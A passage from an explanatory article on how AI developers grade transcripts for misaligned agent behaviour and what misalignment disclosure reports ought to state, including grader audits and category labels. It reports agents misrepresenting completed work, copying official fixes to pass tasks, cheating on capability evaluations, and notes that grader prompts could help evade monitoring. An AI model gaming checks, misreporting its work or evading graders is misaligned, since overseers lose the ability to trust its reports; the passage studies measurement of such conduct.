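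People also seem to agree more easily on a general label. The reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' labels agreed more often on whether there was a shortcut than on its exact category. Islam and Surdeanu's small classifier still recognised unsafe prompts on three of the four topics removed from its training data.

However, a general label works only if the grader can identify why an unfamiliar action is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not flag any case of padding in Kezendirane's tests despite a broad definition, and Claude Opus 4.6 at first did not flag the command that agents used to copy official fixes. Both graders had been given the evidence. A stronger model might do better, but then the rate would depend on which model did the grading, and two developers who both reported "misaligned behaviour" could be counting different things.

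A single total also hides which behaviours improved and which got worse. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI predicts that Sol will misrepresent completed work in ChatGPT in about 30% fewer cases than GPT-5.5. As a coding agent, however, Sol takes severity 3 actions more often. An average of the two would be little help in deciding whether to let the agent run unsupervised.

It makes more sense for the grader to decide first whether anything was wrong, then choose a category or "other". Suppose it flags 3% of transcripts in both May and June, but the share of flags marked "other" rises from 5% to 30%. Someone who looked only at the total would miss that much of the flagged misbehaviour no longer fits the listed categories. This works only for behaviour that the grader flags, so a low "other" share doesn't prove that the list is complete.

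### What a report should state

OpenAI has published a framework for disclosing misalignment. According to ITPro, each report covers what happened, any harm, how the company discovered the behaviour and what it will do next. But OpenAI says that its first six reports don't show how often misalignment occurs, and that the industry has no common standard for such disclosures.

Readers need different information to judge a published rate. The entries below are for an imaginary developer that graded 200,000 transcripts and flagged 1,000 (0.5%).

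| What to state | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Label set | 14 categories with full definitions; "timer tampering" added in May | Check whether a behaviour had a label at the time |
| Grader version | Version 8, with the model, prompt, reasoning effort and threshold; older model regraded with the same version | Judge whether two rates are comparable |
| Audit sample | People read 4,000 random unflagged transcripts and found 2 missed cases | Estimate how many cases the grader missed |
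| Share marked "other" | 120 of the 1,000 flags | See how much flagged behaviour the list doesn't describe |

If people confirmed 900 of the 1,000 flags, the audit adds about 100 missed cases, so the best estimate of the true rate is also 0.5%. Because the audit contained few cases, the plausible range is roughly 0.46% to 0.63%. Without the audit, a reader could not tell whether the grader had missed 100 cases or 10,000.

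The report should also state whether people or a language model read the audit sample. For a claim that something was not observed, it should state the number of transcripts searched, the grader's recall on test cases, and whether those cases were real or synthetic. For a capability estimate like Sol's, it should define cheating and give the result under each way of scoring it, as METR did.

Published reports already contain parts of this. Williams and colleagues list their 20 categories, name the model that graded them and describe which conversations they left out. The GPT-5.6 card defines its two highest severity levels and reports that the judge for one category, fabricated facts, has lower precision. Some details may be hard to publish, since transcripts can contain private data and a full grader prompt could help people evade the grader. A developer could still give the prompt to an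 outside auditor and publish the version number, the category definitions and the audit counts.
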